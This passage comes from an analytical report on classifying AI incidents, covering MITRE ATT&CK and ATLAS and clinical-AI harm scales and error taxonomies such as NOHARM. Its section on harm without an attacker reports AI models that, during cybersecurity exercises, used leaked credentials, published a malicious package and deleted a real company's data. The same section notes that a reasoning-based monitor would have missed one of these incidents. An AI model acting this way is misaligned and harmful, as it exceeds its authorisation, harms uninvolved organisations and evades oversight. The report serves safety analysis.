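Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across techniques and describe autonomous behaviour, and Anthropic is discussing this with MITRE. That seems better than adding an "orchestration" technique, because the degree of autonomy can change from stage to stage. GTG-1002's agent, for example, explored networks without supervision, but a person took over for the final theft of data.

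### Harm without an attacker

GTG-1002 and the Mexican attacker both meant to break in. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three incidents of a different kind in July, and the company found a fourth in August. Its models were doing capture-the-flag exercises on practice machines and had been told they had no internet access. A configuration error had left the connection open, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

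In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of these incidents. The assessment did not use ATT&CK, but plausible entries for the models' actions are easy to find. The table covers the three incidents that Anthropic has studied in depth.

| Model | Action | Entries that would fit | What the entries leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | published a malicious software package, then used leaked credentials to enter a company's database | Supply Chain Compromise, Valid Accounts | its reasoning kept treating the internet as a simulation despite strong evidence against this |
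| Claude Opus 4.7 | downloaded a company's user data and deleted records | Data from Information Repositories, Data Destruction | it recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it |
| Internal research model | broke into accounts that had nothing to do with the exercise | Valid Accounts | it wrongly concluded that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |

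If the connection had been closed, breaking into a practice machine would have been the correct solution to the test, and an analyst could have described it with many of the same ATT&CK labels. The two cases differ in whether the target was real and whether anyone had given permission. ATT&CK has little reason to record either, since the attackers it describes never have permission.

Anthropic blames two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. To examine these faults, Anthropic restarted the models from points partway through the incidents and edited the evidence they saw. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when the edits added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly continued even when the edits made it clearer that its surroundings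 were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer instructions about which systems were off limits might therefore have prevented one incident but perhaps not the other, a difference that can't be inferred from the technique labels.

Causes like these are hard to establish, and that is a good argument for leaving them out of a catalog of techniques. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September it had concluded that it should not have inferred so much about a model's beliefs from the model's own statements. The newer explanation is still a company's assessment of its own products, and the independent evaluator METR has agreed to investigate. An analyst at one of the affected organisations would have had no access to the models' reasoning,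 but could have found the use of stolen credentials in the logs.

Checking a model's actions can also be safer than checking its explanations. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Claude Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse would have blocked all three incidents in the table.

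An evaluator, though, is trying to predict when a model will do something like this. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A list of techniques would not have suggested one, because the unusual element is the model's situation. When Anthropic later built such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true.

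### What MITRE has added

MITRE expanded ATT&CK's coverage of AI in version 19, released in April 2026, by adding Generate Content and an entry for attackers who use public AI services to research their targets. It also replaced Defense Evasion, the most common tactic in Anthropic's data, with two tactics called Stealth and Defense Impairment. According to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), MITRE divided them by whether the attacker intends to blend in with normal activity or disrupt security tools. Anthropic would have to relabel many of its observations to compare them with later ones. Dividing tactics by intent is also awkward for incidents like the ones in Anthropic's tests, because the analyst would have to decide what the model was trying to do before choosing a tactic.

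MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* uses version 19, but none of the labels in that entry covers orchestration, in which an agent links the stages of an attack. Version 20, released in October, added what MITRE calls "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and a record of an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, apparently the one that Dragos helped to investigate. MITRE's summary of the release does not mention autonomous orchestration, so it is unclear whether any of the new techniques covers it.

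MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a separate catalog of attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data. Its coverage of agents has grown quickly. The security company Zenity worked with MITRE on the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques about agents. Entries from 2026 include publishing poisoned tools for agents to use and taking control of an agent on a victim's computer. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), which is part of MITRE, has started to turn the catalog into practical exercises. In the first ones, testers use prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and can choose which model it runs on.

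The ATLAS entry closest to GTG-1002's method is probably Deploy AI Agent. The entry, as reproduced in PromptRiskDB's *Deploy AI Agent*, describes attackers who launch agents inside the victim's environment to act on their behalf. It fits only loosely, because GTG-1002 seems to have run its agent from its own equipment. The entry would also apply to any agent an attacker launched in the victim's environment, however little the agent decided for itself.

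Neither catalog covers harm without an adversary. The July 2026 version of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, and every definition begins with the words "The adversary is". In an ATLAS incident, an AI system is normally an attacker's target or tool, and the models in Anthropic's tests were neither. An analyst who treated the model itself as the adversary, which the organisations it broke into might find reasonable, would still find no tactic in ATT&CK or ATLAS for trying to finish an exercise. They also have no tactic for the Medicare agent's search for spending figures.

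MITRE may be right to leave accidents out of ATT&CK and ATLAS. Defenders find these catalogs useful because each entry describes something an attacker might try, and a long list of accidents would make them less useful. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, treat ATLAS as a source about adversaries and look elsewhere for records of failures. Their main example is the AI Incident Database, which had 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, including one in which an autonomous car killed a pedestrian. An incident doesn't have to involve an attacker to be included, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most reports contain only basic facts, because contributors fill in the optional fields for harm and cause inconsistently.

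A few people are writing catalogs in which the agent is the actor. AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1* (2026) is a small independent one organised, like MITRE's, into tactics and techniques. It may suit incidents like Anthropic's better, but a security team is much less likely to know its terms.

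## What do medical harm scales reveal about AI-generated clinical advice?

Because a doctor can hurt a patient by doing nothing, medicine distinguishes errors of commission (doing something harmful) from errors of omission (failing to do something the patient needed). ATT&CK, by contrast, describes only actions, and CWE can record a missing check only in code that somebody has written. Medicine also has harm scales that rate severity, so a grader can separate a missed cancer from a missed reminder about sunscreen.

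A research team led by physicians at Stanford and Harvard developed NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine), which applies both ideas to AI models in unusual detail. According to ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, a model reads a case in which a generalist doctor asked a specialist for advice, and writes a plan in its own words. Other AI models then mark the plan against a rubric from specialists. The team published its first results in December 2025 and has since tested newer models with a revised method.

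### From 100 consultations to 12,747 ratings

The cases began as electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care in 2023 and 2024. In these consultations, a primary care doctor sends a written question about a patient, and a specialist reads the patient's chart and replies without an appointment. The researchers collected 4,356 of these exchanges and picked 149 candidates with enough detail and clinical significance. They changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values to protect patients' identities. Specialists then had to approve both the case and the recommended care, which left ten cases in each of ten specialties. The 2026 version adds ten variants of each case, with altered details that should not change the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

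To write a rubric, the researchers needed a list of things a doctor might do in each case. They asked eight language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, for good and bad suggestions and got 17,278. Merging duplicates left 4,249, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each option without seeing each other's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings.

A recommendation that matches none of the options on the list doesn't affect the score. The options come from eight models dating from 2025 or earlier, so a newer model could recommend something dangerous that none of those models suggested, and its score would not drop.

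### One action on the rating scale

The raters used a nine-point scale that combines two older instruments, the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method and WHO's patient safety framework. In the RAND/UCLA method, a panel of experts judges whether a treatment's expected benefits outweigh its expected harms. The definitions of mild, moderate and severe harm come from the WHO framework.

| Rating | Judgement of the action | Error if the plan gets it wrong |
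|---|---|---|
| 1 | should not be recommended | severe, commission |
| 2 | should not be recommended | moderate, commission |
| 3 | should not be recommended | mild, commission |
| 4 to 6 | uncertain | none |
| 7 | should be recommended | mild, omission |
| 8 | should be recommended | moderate, omission |
| 9 | should be recommended | severe, omission |

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her skin turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. She has recovered and wants to continue treatment, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised withholding that dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested giving it more slowly, with drugs to dampen any reaction.

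To illustrate with invented ratings, suppose all three raters gave "proceed with the next infusion" a 1. The older model's plan then contains a severe error of commission. If one rater had given that action a 2 instead, the error would be moderate, because the researchers call an error severe only when all three raters do. Suppose also that all three gave "refer urgently to an allergy specialist" a 9. Any plan without the referral then has a severe error of omission, and a plan that partly covers the referral gets half credit.

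Using one scale for both judgements is quick, but it mixes how sure the experts are that an action is right with how much the action matters. Everyone might agree that a patient should wear sunscreen, so an ordinary appropriateness panel would rate the advice 9. On this scale a rater has to give it a 7, since forgetting it would do little harm. A risky operation that could save or kill the patient is a more awkward case, because it might well be rated 5, which carries no harm level.

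### Weighing a severe error against a mild one

A single score also requires deciding how many mild errors equal a severe one. In 2025 the researchers borrowed a third instrument, the weighting of a US patient safety composite that combines hospital complications into one figure. The 2026 version gives mild errors a weight of 1, moderate ones 8 and severe ones 24. The researchers tried many combinations and chose these weights because small changes to them hardly alter the ranking of the models. This makes the ranking dependable, but it doesn't show that a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

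The main score, F1, combines recall and precision. Recall is the weighted share of the needed actions that the plan includes, and precision is the weighted share of the plan's recommendations that the raters considered appropriate. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a plan has to do well on both to score well.

A hypothetical case has seven needed actions: one would be severe to omit, two moderate and four mild. Their weights total 44. The table compares two plans, neither of which recommends anything inappropriate.

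| Plan | Recall if all actions count equally | Weighted recall | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except the severe item | 86% | 45% | 63% |
| Only the severe item | 14% | 55% | 71% |

The weights rightly reverse the order, since only the first plan could do severe harm. But the second plan still gets 71% despite leaving out six of the seven things the patient needs. An F1 score doesn't show how often a model's advice is dangerous, so evaluators also have to report the share of cases with a severe error.

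### Results in 2025 and 2026

The first results covered 31 models, which have since been replaced by newer ones. Their advice had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. The 2026 version tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical articles or guidelines before answering, and the highest rate of potential severe harm was 24.6%. The method had changed and the researchers kept some older models for comparison, so the higher figure doesn't mean that models got worse. The clinical tools did better overall than the general models and were less affected by changes to case details.

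The newest scores come from companies with products to sell. Mullie (2026), in *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study*, reports that his company's clinical tool outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. In a late November press release, PMLiVE's *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework*, Medscape's model scored 88.6% and unnamed competitors scored 86.2%, 84.5% and 80.0%. These are presumably overall scores rather than the share of consultations that were safe.

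The researchers published 30% of the cases in June 2026, so companies have had a chance to prepare. To see what cheating would look like, the researchers built two systems that exploited the published cases. Both scored nearly perfectly on those cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the models in the 2026 study showed that pattern, but the check doesn't cover models that companies tested later.

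### A model that only reassures

The 2025 study included a reference model that only reassures and never recommends a treatment, test or referral. It shows how much harm ratings depend on what evaluators count as harm.

| What evaluators count | Reassurance-only model | Worst real models |
|---|---|---|
| Severe errors of commission in 100 cases | 0 | probably 11 or more |
| All severe errors in 100 cases | 29 | about 40 |
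| Cases with at least one severe error | 1 in 3.5 | 1 in 4.5 |

An evaluator whose catalog listed only wrongful acts would find no errors and call this the safest model in the study, just as an empty function passes every security test. When omissions are included, it has 29 severe errors, still fewer than the worst real models. Only the measure in the last row ranks it below every real model.

The last two rows conflict because the errors are spread differently across cases. One case in 3.5 is about 29 in 100, so the reference model makes roughly one severe error in each case it fails. One in 4.5 is about 22 in 100. If the same model is worst on both measures, it makes nearly two severe errors in each of those cases. A patient who wants to know the chance of getting dangerous advice needs the number of cases with severe errors, while the total number of errors is more useful to a doctor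 who has to find and correct each one before acting on the plan.

The "11 or more" in the first row is an inference from the totals. A model that recommends nothing already makes almost every possible omission, so the worst models' 11 extra severe errors must mostly be harmful recommendations. These models gave enough useful advice to prevent some patients from being harmed by omissions, but their bad advice harmed others.

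Telling a seriously ill patient not to worry can reasonably be seen as a harmful act, and a catalog with an entry for false reassurance would catch this model. It would still miss a model that described the symptoms neutrally and accurately, even though the patient would be no better off.

In the 2026 version, a baseline that does nothing again had more potential for harm than every language model. The researchers use this result to argue that a hospital that avoids imperfect AI out of caution may leave patients worse off, because specialists are scarce in many places and some patients would then get no advice.

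### Why most severe errors are omissions

Omissions made up 76.6% of the AI models' severe errors in the 2025 results and more than 80% in 2026. Some of this comes from the rubric, because a program that chose options at random in 2025 would also have made mostly omissions (63.9% of its severe errors). That year, the models made about 3.3 severe omissions for each severe commission, compared with about 1.8 for random choice. The models therefore do lean towards leaving things out, but by much less than the 76.6% share alone would indicate.

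The marking also adds to the number of omissions. The researchers found that their AI grader was very strict and often scored an action as missing when a plan implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor who reads "start this drug" may assume someone will check on the patient in a month, so both models and generalist physicians may leave that out, even though the instructions asked for a full plan.

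Still, the scoring method does not fully explain the finding. When the researchers dropped whole types of action from the scoring, such as counselling or referrals, their conclusions and the ranking of the models hardly changed. They also found that omissions made up a larger share of severe errors in models with lower overall scores.

Other tests have found the same thing with different scales. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) used a scale written for conversations with people at risk of suicide. An AI judge rated whether the chatbot had confirmed the risk, and 45 of its 90 ratings were "high potential for harm" because the chatbot had failed to find out whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. A filter that scans for harmful sentences would not detect this omission.

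Counting omissions against a model can favour models that recommend everything, since a long list of tests and referrals will contain whatever the specialist wanted. The precision score is meant to penalise this, and the models ranked in nearly the same order when the researchers also penalised overlong answers. However, the researchers told raters to consider only medical harm to the patient and to ignore cost. A needless scan therefore lowers a model's score only to the extent that the scan itself harms the patient, and a hospital that pays for the scans would want a stricter test.

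### Models and clinicians on the same scale

Doctors make both kinds of error too, so a harm scale can be used to compare them directly with AI models. Most benchmarks of AI-written code lack such a comparison with people. The 2025 study compared its models with ten generalist physicians, and the best models did better on safety. In April 2026 the researchers ran a study with 101 physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary reference sources and no AI, two with GPT-5.4 available in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The same AI grader scored their plans against the same rubrics.

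Physicians did better with AI than without it, but still scored below many AI models working alone. The chat records suggest this was because they made limited use of the assistant. In cases where they used it, they sent an average of 1.8 messages, and they often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their own plans or GPT-5.4's advice alone. A test that recorded only harmful acts could not have shown this, because the benefit came from actions the physicians had left out.

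The comparison is probably a little unfair to the physicians, because a busy doctor writing for a colleague leaves out the obvious, while a model isn't short of time and can include it. Some of the physicians' omissions may be things they would have done anyway.

Whether models or clinicians omit more also depends on the task. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (2026), a comparison from Kenya, found that models did much better than clinicians on both omitted information and the severity of possible harm. On a five-point scale where higher scores meant less severe possible harm, the clinicians averaged 3.16 and every model scored above 4.25.

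*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) found the reverse for hospital records about patients with acute poisoning. Physicians' records averaged 0.68 omissions, compared with 1.45 for GPT-5.1's and 1.62 for DeepSeek-V3.2's. Fabrication, the error people most often associate with AI, occurred at about the same rate for all three, roughly one in every four records. An evaluator using a borrowed list of errors with no entry for omissions would have found a much smaller difference between the models and the physicians.

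### Harm that has not happened

A benchmark has no patients, so an evaluator who applied the NCC MERP index literally would have to put every error in the lowest categories. Evaluators therefore rate the harm an error could have caused instead of actual harm.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* openly reworded an eight-level scale from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to cover potential harm. Level 0 means no potential for harm, level 2 a potential need for more treatment, and level 7 potential death. An emergency physician then graded every error in GPT-4's summaries.

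On a scale of potential harm like this one, raters have to imagine which safeguards are in place, and two raters who imagine different hospitals may grade the same error differently. Suppose a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy. The patient could die, so the error might deserve a 7. But the next doctor may not prescribe penicillin, or may ask about allergies first, and then the omission causes no harm. A grade for actual harm would instead reflect the safeguards that hospital had in place that day. The levels also overlap, since the definitions of levels 4 and 5 both mention lifelong bodily or psychological injury.

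Evaluators can narrow the question of harm by stating who receives the advice. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function* (2026) tested chatbots on doses for older patients, whose kidneys may clear a drug slowly. Raters graded the harm each answer could cause if a physician received it as pharmaceutical advice, using WHO's scale from "none" to "death". They scored the answer's quality separately, which seems wise because a well-explained answer with one wrong number can be especially dangerous.

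NOHARM assumes that a clinician applies the model's plan directly and treats it as complete. This puts every model under the same conditions, but few doctors would say they work that way. NOHARM presents its rates as describing this set of cases under this rubric, not as rates of injury in real clinics. The cases are also unusual, because each one had puzzled a doctor enough to ask a specialist. A rate of 24.6% would probably be a large overestimate for routine questions, and the study provides no evidence about emergencies or hospital inpatients.

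### Agreement between raters

The physicians who rated NOHARM's options reached 95.5% concordance on the appropriate and inappropriate ones under the RAND/UCLA rule, which treats ratings as concordant if they fall within three neighbouring points. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as concordant, even though on this scale they mean that omitting the option would cause mild, moderate and severe harm respectively. The 95.5% is good evidence that the physicians agreed on what to do, but much weaker evidence that they agreed on how much harm a patient would suffer otherwise. A stricter figure is more reassuring, since in 84% of cases the three ratings were identical or only one differed, by a single point.

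If two specialists rate an omission 9 and the third rates it 8, NOHARM classes it as moderate rather than severe and cuts its weight from 24 to 8. Requiring unanimity keeps one alarmed rater from determining the results, but it also leaves some errors that two of the three specialists considered severe out of NOHARM's count of severe errors.

*Large language models management of complex medication regimens* shows how much the rule can change a result. Clinicians looked for life-threatening errors in recommendations from models that are now obsolete. Each model received 49 ratings across seven cases, or seven per case.

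| Model | Cases in which at least one clinician reported a life-threatening error | Share of all ratings that reported one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7 of 7 | 38.8% |
| GPT-4 | 3 of 7 | 16.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 6 of 7 | 28.6% |
| Claude 2 | 7 of 7 | 57.1% |

By the first count, GPT-3.5 endangered every patient. But clinicians reported a life-threatening error in only 19 of its 49 ratings. Since every case had at least one such rating, all seven clinicians can have reported one in at most two cases. The rate is therefore 100% if one clinician's report is enough, and at most 29% if all seven must agree. The first count also hides the large difference between GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 in the last column.

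A more specific classification can help raters agree on the type of error, as Taib and colleagues found for medication, but it doesn't measure how likely the next doctor is to notice a mistake. Automated grading doesn't remove the disagreement either. NOHARM's grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.80 against 0.78. That comparison concerned whether a plan contained a given action. Three raters had already fixed the severity of leaving it out.

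## Which errors of clinical AI do medical error classifications describe poorly?

Harm scales and omission categories were written for people treating patients. Evaluators can use them to grade an AI system's mistake but learn little from them about how the system came to make it, so some patient safety researchers have written new classifications. These fill gaps, but most still describe one answer at a time, and some failures of clinical AI can be seen only by comparing many answers.

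### Errors sorted by stage

In *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, Hose, Handley and colleagues present a classification from the American hospital group MedStar Health. It separates errors in what an AI system receives (input) from errors in what it produces (output), with specific types for each. Chatbots answering 27 medical questions from patients made 45 errors, 42% of them omissions. An AI scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note, made 66 errors in 11 simulated visits, 83% of them omissions.

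The scribe figures match those for one of two products in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), a study from the same group. The researchers turned recordings of 11 real visits into scripts, and two medical residents read each script aloud to each product. The 66 errors therefore seem to come from 22 draft notes, an average of three per note. The other product made 61 errors on the same scripts, but only 54% were omissions. A quarter were correct text that was irrelevant or in the wrong place, compared with 6% for the first product.

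Omissions are not always the most common type of error. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that could also see the medicine packets, and found 36 errors of commission and 10 omissions. In one error, the scribe recorded "no known allergies" for a patient who was allergic to prawns.

The category for irrelevant or misplaced text is a useful addition. Many lists of medical errors would have no place for such text because it is neither false nor missing, but it clutters a note and can easily cause a doctor to overlook an important line.

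The input stage could be useful too. If a note names the wrong drug, the microphone may have missed the name, or the model may have changed a correctly captured name. A medication error classification would record both as wrong-drug errors, although the hospital would need a better microphone to fix the first and a better model to fix the second. Hose and colleagues claim only to have shown that the system is useful for output errors, so the input stage still needs a proper test.

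### How often does a scribe invent things?

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) divides errors into omissions and hallucinations. Hallucinations are statements in a note that the consultation transcript doesn't support, and they come in four types: invented information (fabrication), denial of a clinically relevant fact (negation), unsupported guesses at a cause, and mixing of unrelated topics. An error is major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and otherwise minor.

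Over 18 experiments, the researchers collected 450 notes, most of them written by GPT-4. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The reviewers found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes and counted 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts as omissions. They rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 17% of the omissions.

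Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of an individual error, but the two rates can't be compared directly, because the hallucination rate is measured against the note and the omission rate against the much longer transcript. The doctors found 84 major hallucinations and 286 major omissions, or about 0.2 and 0.6 per note. A hospital that checked only for hallucinations would therefore miss most of the major errors.

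The rates are old, since they come from a 2023 version of GPT-4. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the starting prompts.

### When an addition is not an error

Counting every unsupported statement as a hallucination makes sense for a doctor's note, which should contain only what happened in the consultation, but much less sense for a document that has to explain something.

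The molecular tumour board at Essen University Hospital in Germany, a panel of specialists who use genetic findings to recommend cancer treatment, writes reports that few patients can follow. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (Pakull, Bender and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could draft plain-language versions. A good draft explains what a biomarker is, although the board's report doesn't. A grader who treated that as a hallucination would penalise a useful explanation and prefer a draft that repeated the jargon.

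Pakull and colleagues solved this by giving each error a scope. Internal errors concern the patient's own report, and external errors concern general medical knowledge. A correct explanation of a biomarker is then not an error, a wrong one is an external factual error, and a missing one is an external omission. The drawback is that comparing two texts is no longer enough. Graders must also know whether the explanation is right and whether the patient needs it, so the researchers used seven cancer specialists.

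### Applying the right rule to the wrong patient

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on real patient records from England's National Health Service. The model read each patient's coded history, listed any medication problems and proposed what to do. A clinician judged its answers for 277 patients. The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, but its output was completely correct for only 46.9% of the 277.

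The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence when information was missing | 51 | advising a patient to stop methotrexate without asking the specialist who manages it |
| Guideline applied without regard to the patient | 49 | restarting four heart medicines that a frail woman of 80 had stopped nine months earlier |
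| Misunderstanding of how care works in the UK | 30 | treating two strengths of ramipril, prescribed together to make up one dose, as a mistake |
| Factual error | 25 | describing a heart drug as an opioid |
| Unsafe route to a sensible goal | 23 | stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

A medication error classification could label the ramipril advice as a dose error, since the patient would take 2.5 mg a day instead of the intended 3.75 mg. That label doesn't distinguish this error from a slip in arithmetic, though a better calculator would not have helped here. Harm grades leave out even more. On WHO's scale, about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or mild harm if someone had followed the advice, and only one might have caused severe harm. Those grades are mildly reassuring about this task, but they don't show that the model tends to follow guidelines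 too literally, which could matter far more in an emergency department.

Normand and colleagues report that failures of contextual reasoning outnumbered factual errors by about six to one (153 to 25). The ratio depends on how they sorted the cases. They count all 30 misunderstandings of UK practice as contextual, but also write that these failures indicate a gap in the model's basic knowledge. Counting all 30 as factual errors gives 123 to 55, or a little over two to one. That probably goes too far, because the prompt stated that doctors often prescribe two strengths together to reach a dose, and the model still treated some of these prescriptions as mistakes. On either count, most failures were not simply due to missing medical facts.

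Some of the overconfidence may come from the test's design. The prompt required specific actions and didn't allow the model to refer a patient to a specialist without saying what should happen next. The model also was given no free-text notes and couldn't ask for more information.

Older medical classifications describe these failures fairly well. Most include systemic factors behind an error, which would cover an incomplete record or an instruction to act decisively. Some also classify the thinking behind a mistake. An evaluator who borrows only the error types and the harm scale leaves out the parts that would describe these failures best.

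### Faults that no single answer shows

In the NHS study, the model misdescribed Monomil XL, a brand of heart medicine, in three patients. It implied once that the drug contained clopidogrel, once that it was a calcium channel blocker and once that it was an opioid. A reviewer who read one of these records would see an isolated factual error, and would have to compare all three to suspect that the model is unreliable about this product and that every patient who takes it is at risk.

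Pakull and colleagues tested two prompts on the same 25 patients with the model Llama-3.3-70B. One prompt included examples written by an expert, and in six patients' documents the model copied material from those examples, such as a drug that was wrong for the patient or the name of an irrelevant clinical trial. Specialists recorded 18 critical errors of this kind, meaning errors that could harm a patient. An error count treats them as 18 separate mistakes, but they have one cause, and changing the prompt could fix them all.

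Asgari and colleagues grade risk with a framework they adapted from safety standards for medical devices. It considers how many people an error affects, classing one death as major but several deaths as catastrophic. However, a doctor who reads a single note can't tell whether the same fault has reached other patients. Somebody has to search for the fault across notes before anyone can grade how many people it affects.

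Changes to a system cause a similar difficulty. Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract a list of facts from each transcript before writing the note. Compared with an earlier prompt, major hallucinations rose from 4 to 25 over 25 notes, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. The researchers caught this because they ran both versions on the same consultations. If a supplier made such a change to a scribe already in use, each bad note would look like any other bad note, and a classification that didn't record the software version wouldn't show that the errors had a common origin.

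The automatic scores were also misleading when Pakull and colleagues' examples were added. The drafts came closer to the experts' wording, but the share of documents with at least one critical error rose from 20% to 40%. With only 25 patients, the difference was not statistically significant, but it is large enough that a hospital shouldn't approve an update on automatic scores alone.

Medical error classifications also poorly describe the mistakes that clinicians accept. Biro and colleagues point out that a doctor can spot a false statement by reading the note, but has to remember the visit to notice that something is missing. This is harder if the doctor has seen several more patients before checking the note. Omissions, the most common error in their study, may therefore also be the errors that doctors are least likely to catch.

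The NHS study suggests that a system's answers can sway even an expert reviewer. The clinician saw the system's answer before judging each patient, and in 95.7% of cases agreed with it about whether there was a problem. Normand and colleagues estimated from repeated runs that agreement should have been at most 87.8%, because the system often gave different answers for the same patient. They attribute the difference of about 8 percentage points to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. When a reviewer accepts a system's mistake, it isn't counted as an error, and no choice of categories can correct for that.

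### What device incident reports can record

Hospitals and manufacturers in the United States report problems with medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them.

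The reports are often incomplete or misleading. None gave the location of the event, and 73% didn't specify whether the reporter was a health professional. Two were labelled "death", but according to the text of both, the device was not to blame. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) reviewed 429 reports and judged 108 potentially related to AI. Another 148 contained too little information to tell.

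Better forms would fix some of this, but Babic and colleagues point out that a system for reporting individual events has nowhere to record a fault that shows up only across many patients. Suppose a device estimates that each of 100 patients has an 80% chance of having a disease, and only 30 of them have it. The device is badly calibrated, but no single result is evidence of a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The same problem arises when a device gradually gets worse because the patients have changed. Babic and colleagues concede that the FDA didn't design the database for such problems, and they suggest that manufacturers also report every three months on significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use.

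The codes in the reports come from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), and the FDA tells reporters in its guidance to learn them before filing. The IMDRF list of device problems has 27 top-level categories, and AI falls under the one for computer software. The release notes from IMDRF (2026) list no new terms for device problems, but they do include a revision to the software entry. Regulators apparently expect the existing codes to cover AI failures, since the coding guide from IMDRF (2026) includes a worked example of AI software failing on a chest X-ray.

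Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, applied these codes to 903 AI devices. Among the 43 that manufacturers had recalled, 12 had problems with how people used the device and 11 had software problems. The borrowed list includes a category for usage problems, which a list written only about models might have left out.

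For 826 of the 903 devices, Ren and colleagues found no problem report in MAUDE and no safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. Manufacturers had still recalled 22 of those 826 devices, about half of all the recalls, so a lack of reports doesn't show that a device is safe. Babic and colleagues also note that doctors may ignore a tool they find useless, and that nobody has to report this.

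The dispute over TruDi, a surgical navigation system, shows how little device reports can settle. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, two stroke victims have sued, alleging that the system's AI contributed to their injuries, and one of them argues that the product was safer before the company added AI. Reuters could not verify the allegations. The current owner, Integra LifeSciences, replies that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. That is about all a device report can prove. Testing whether the AI made TruDi less safe would require comparing results before and after the update, and counting the operations that went well.

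### Is hallucination just a factual error?

Sceptics could reply that medicine already has an adequate category for most of these errors. They could argue that a wrong dose is as dangerous from a chatbot as from a tired doctor, and that a new term only obscures the error. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) gives the example of an AI that says patients having a heart attack must not take aspirin. "Factual error" fully describes this false medical claim.

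Clinicians also write notes that include things nobody said. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts, the clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's, but fewer omissions. Using the same category for unsupported text from both makes this comparison possible.

The reply fails when a statement is unsupported but happens to be true. Suppose a scribe writes that a patient has no chest pain, although the doctor never asked. If the patient has none, the note contains no factual error, but the next doctor will assume that someone checked and may not ask again. It therefore makes sense to separate factual errors from content that the source documents don't support, as *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* does in its plan for checking AI-written discharge documents.

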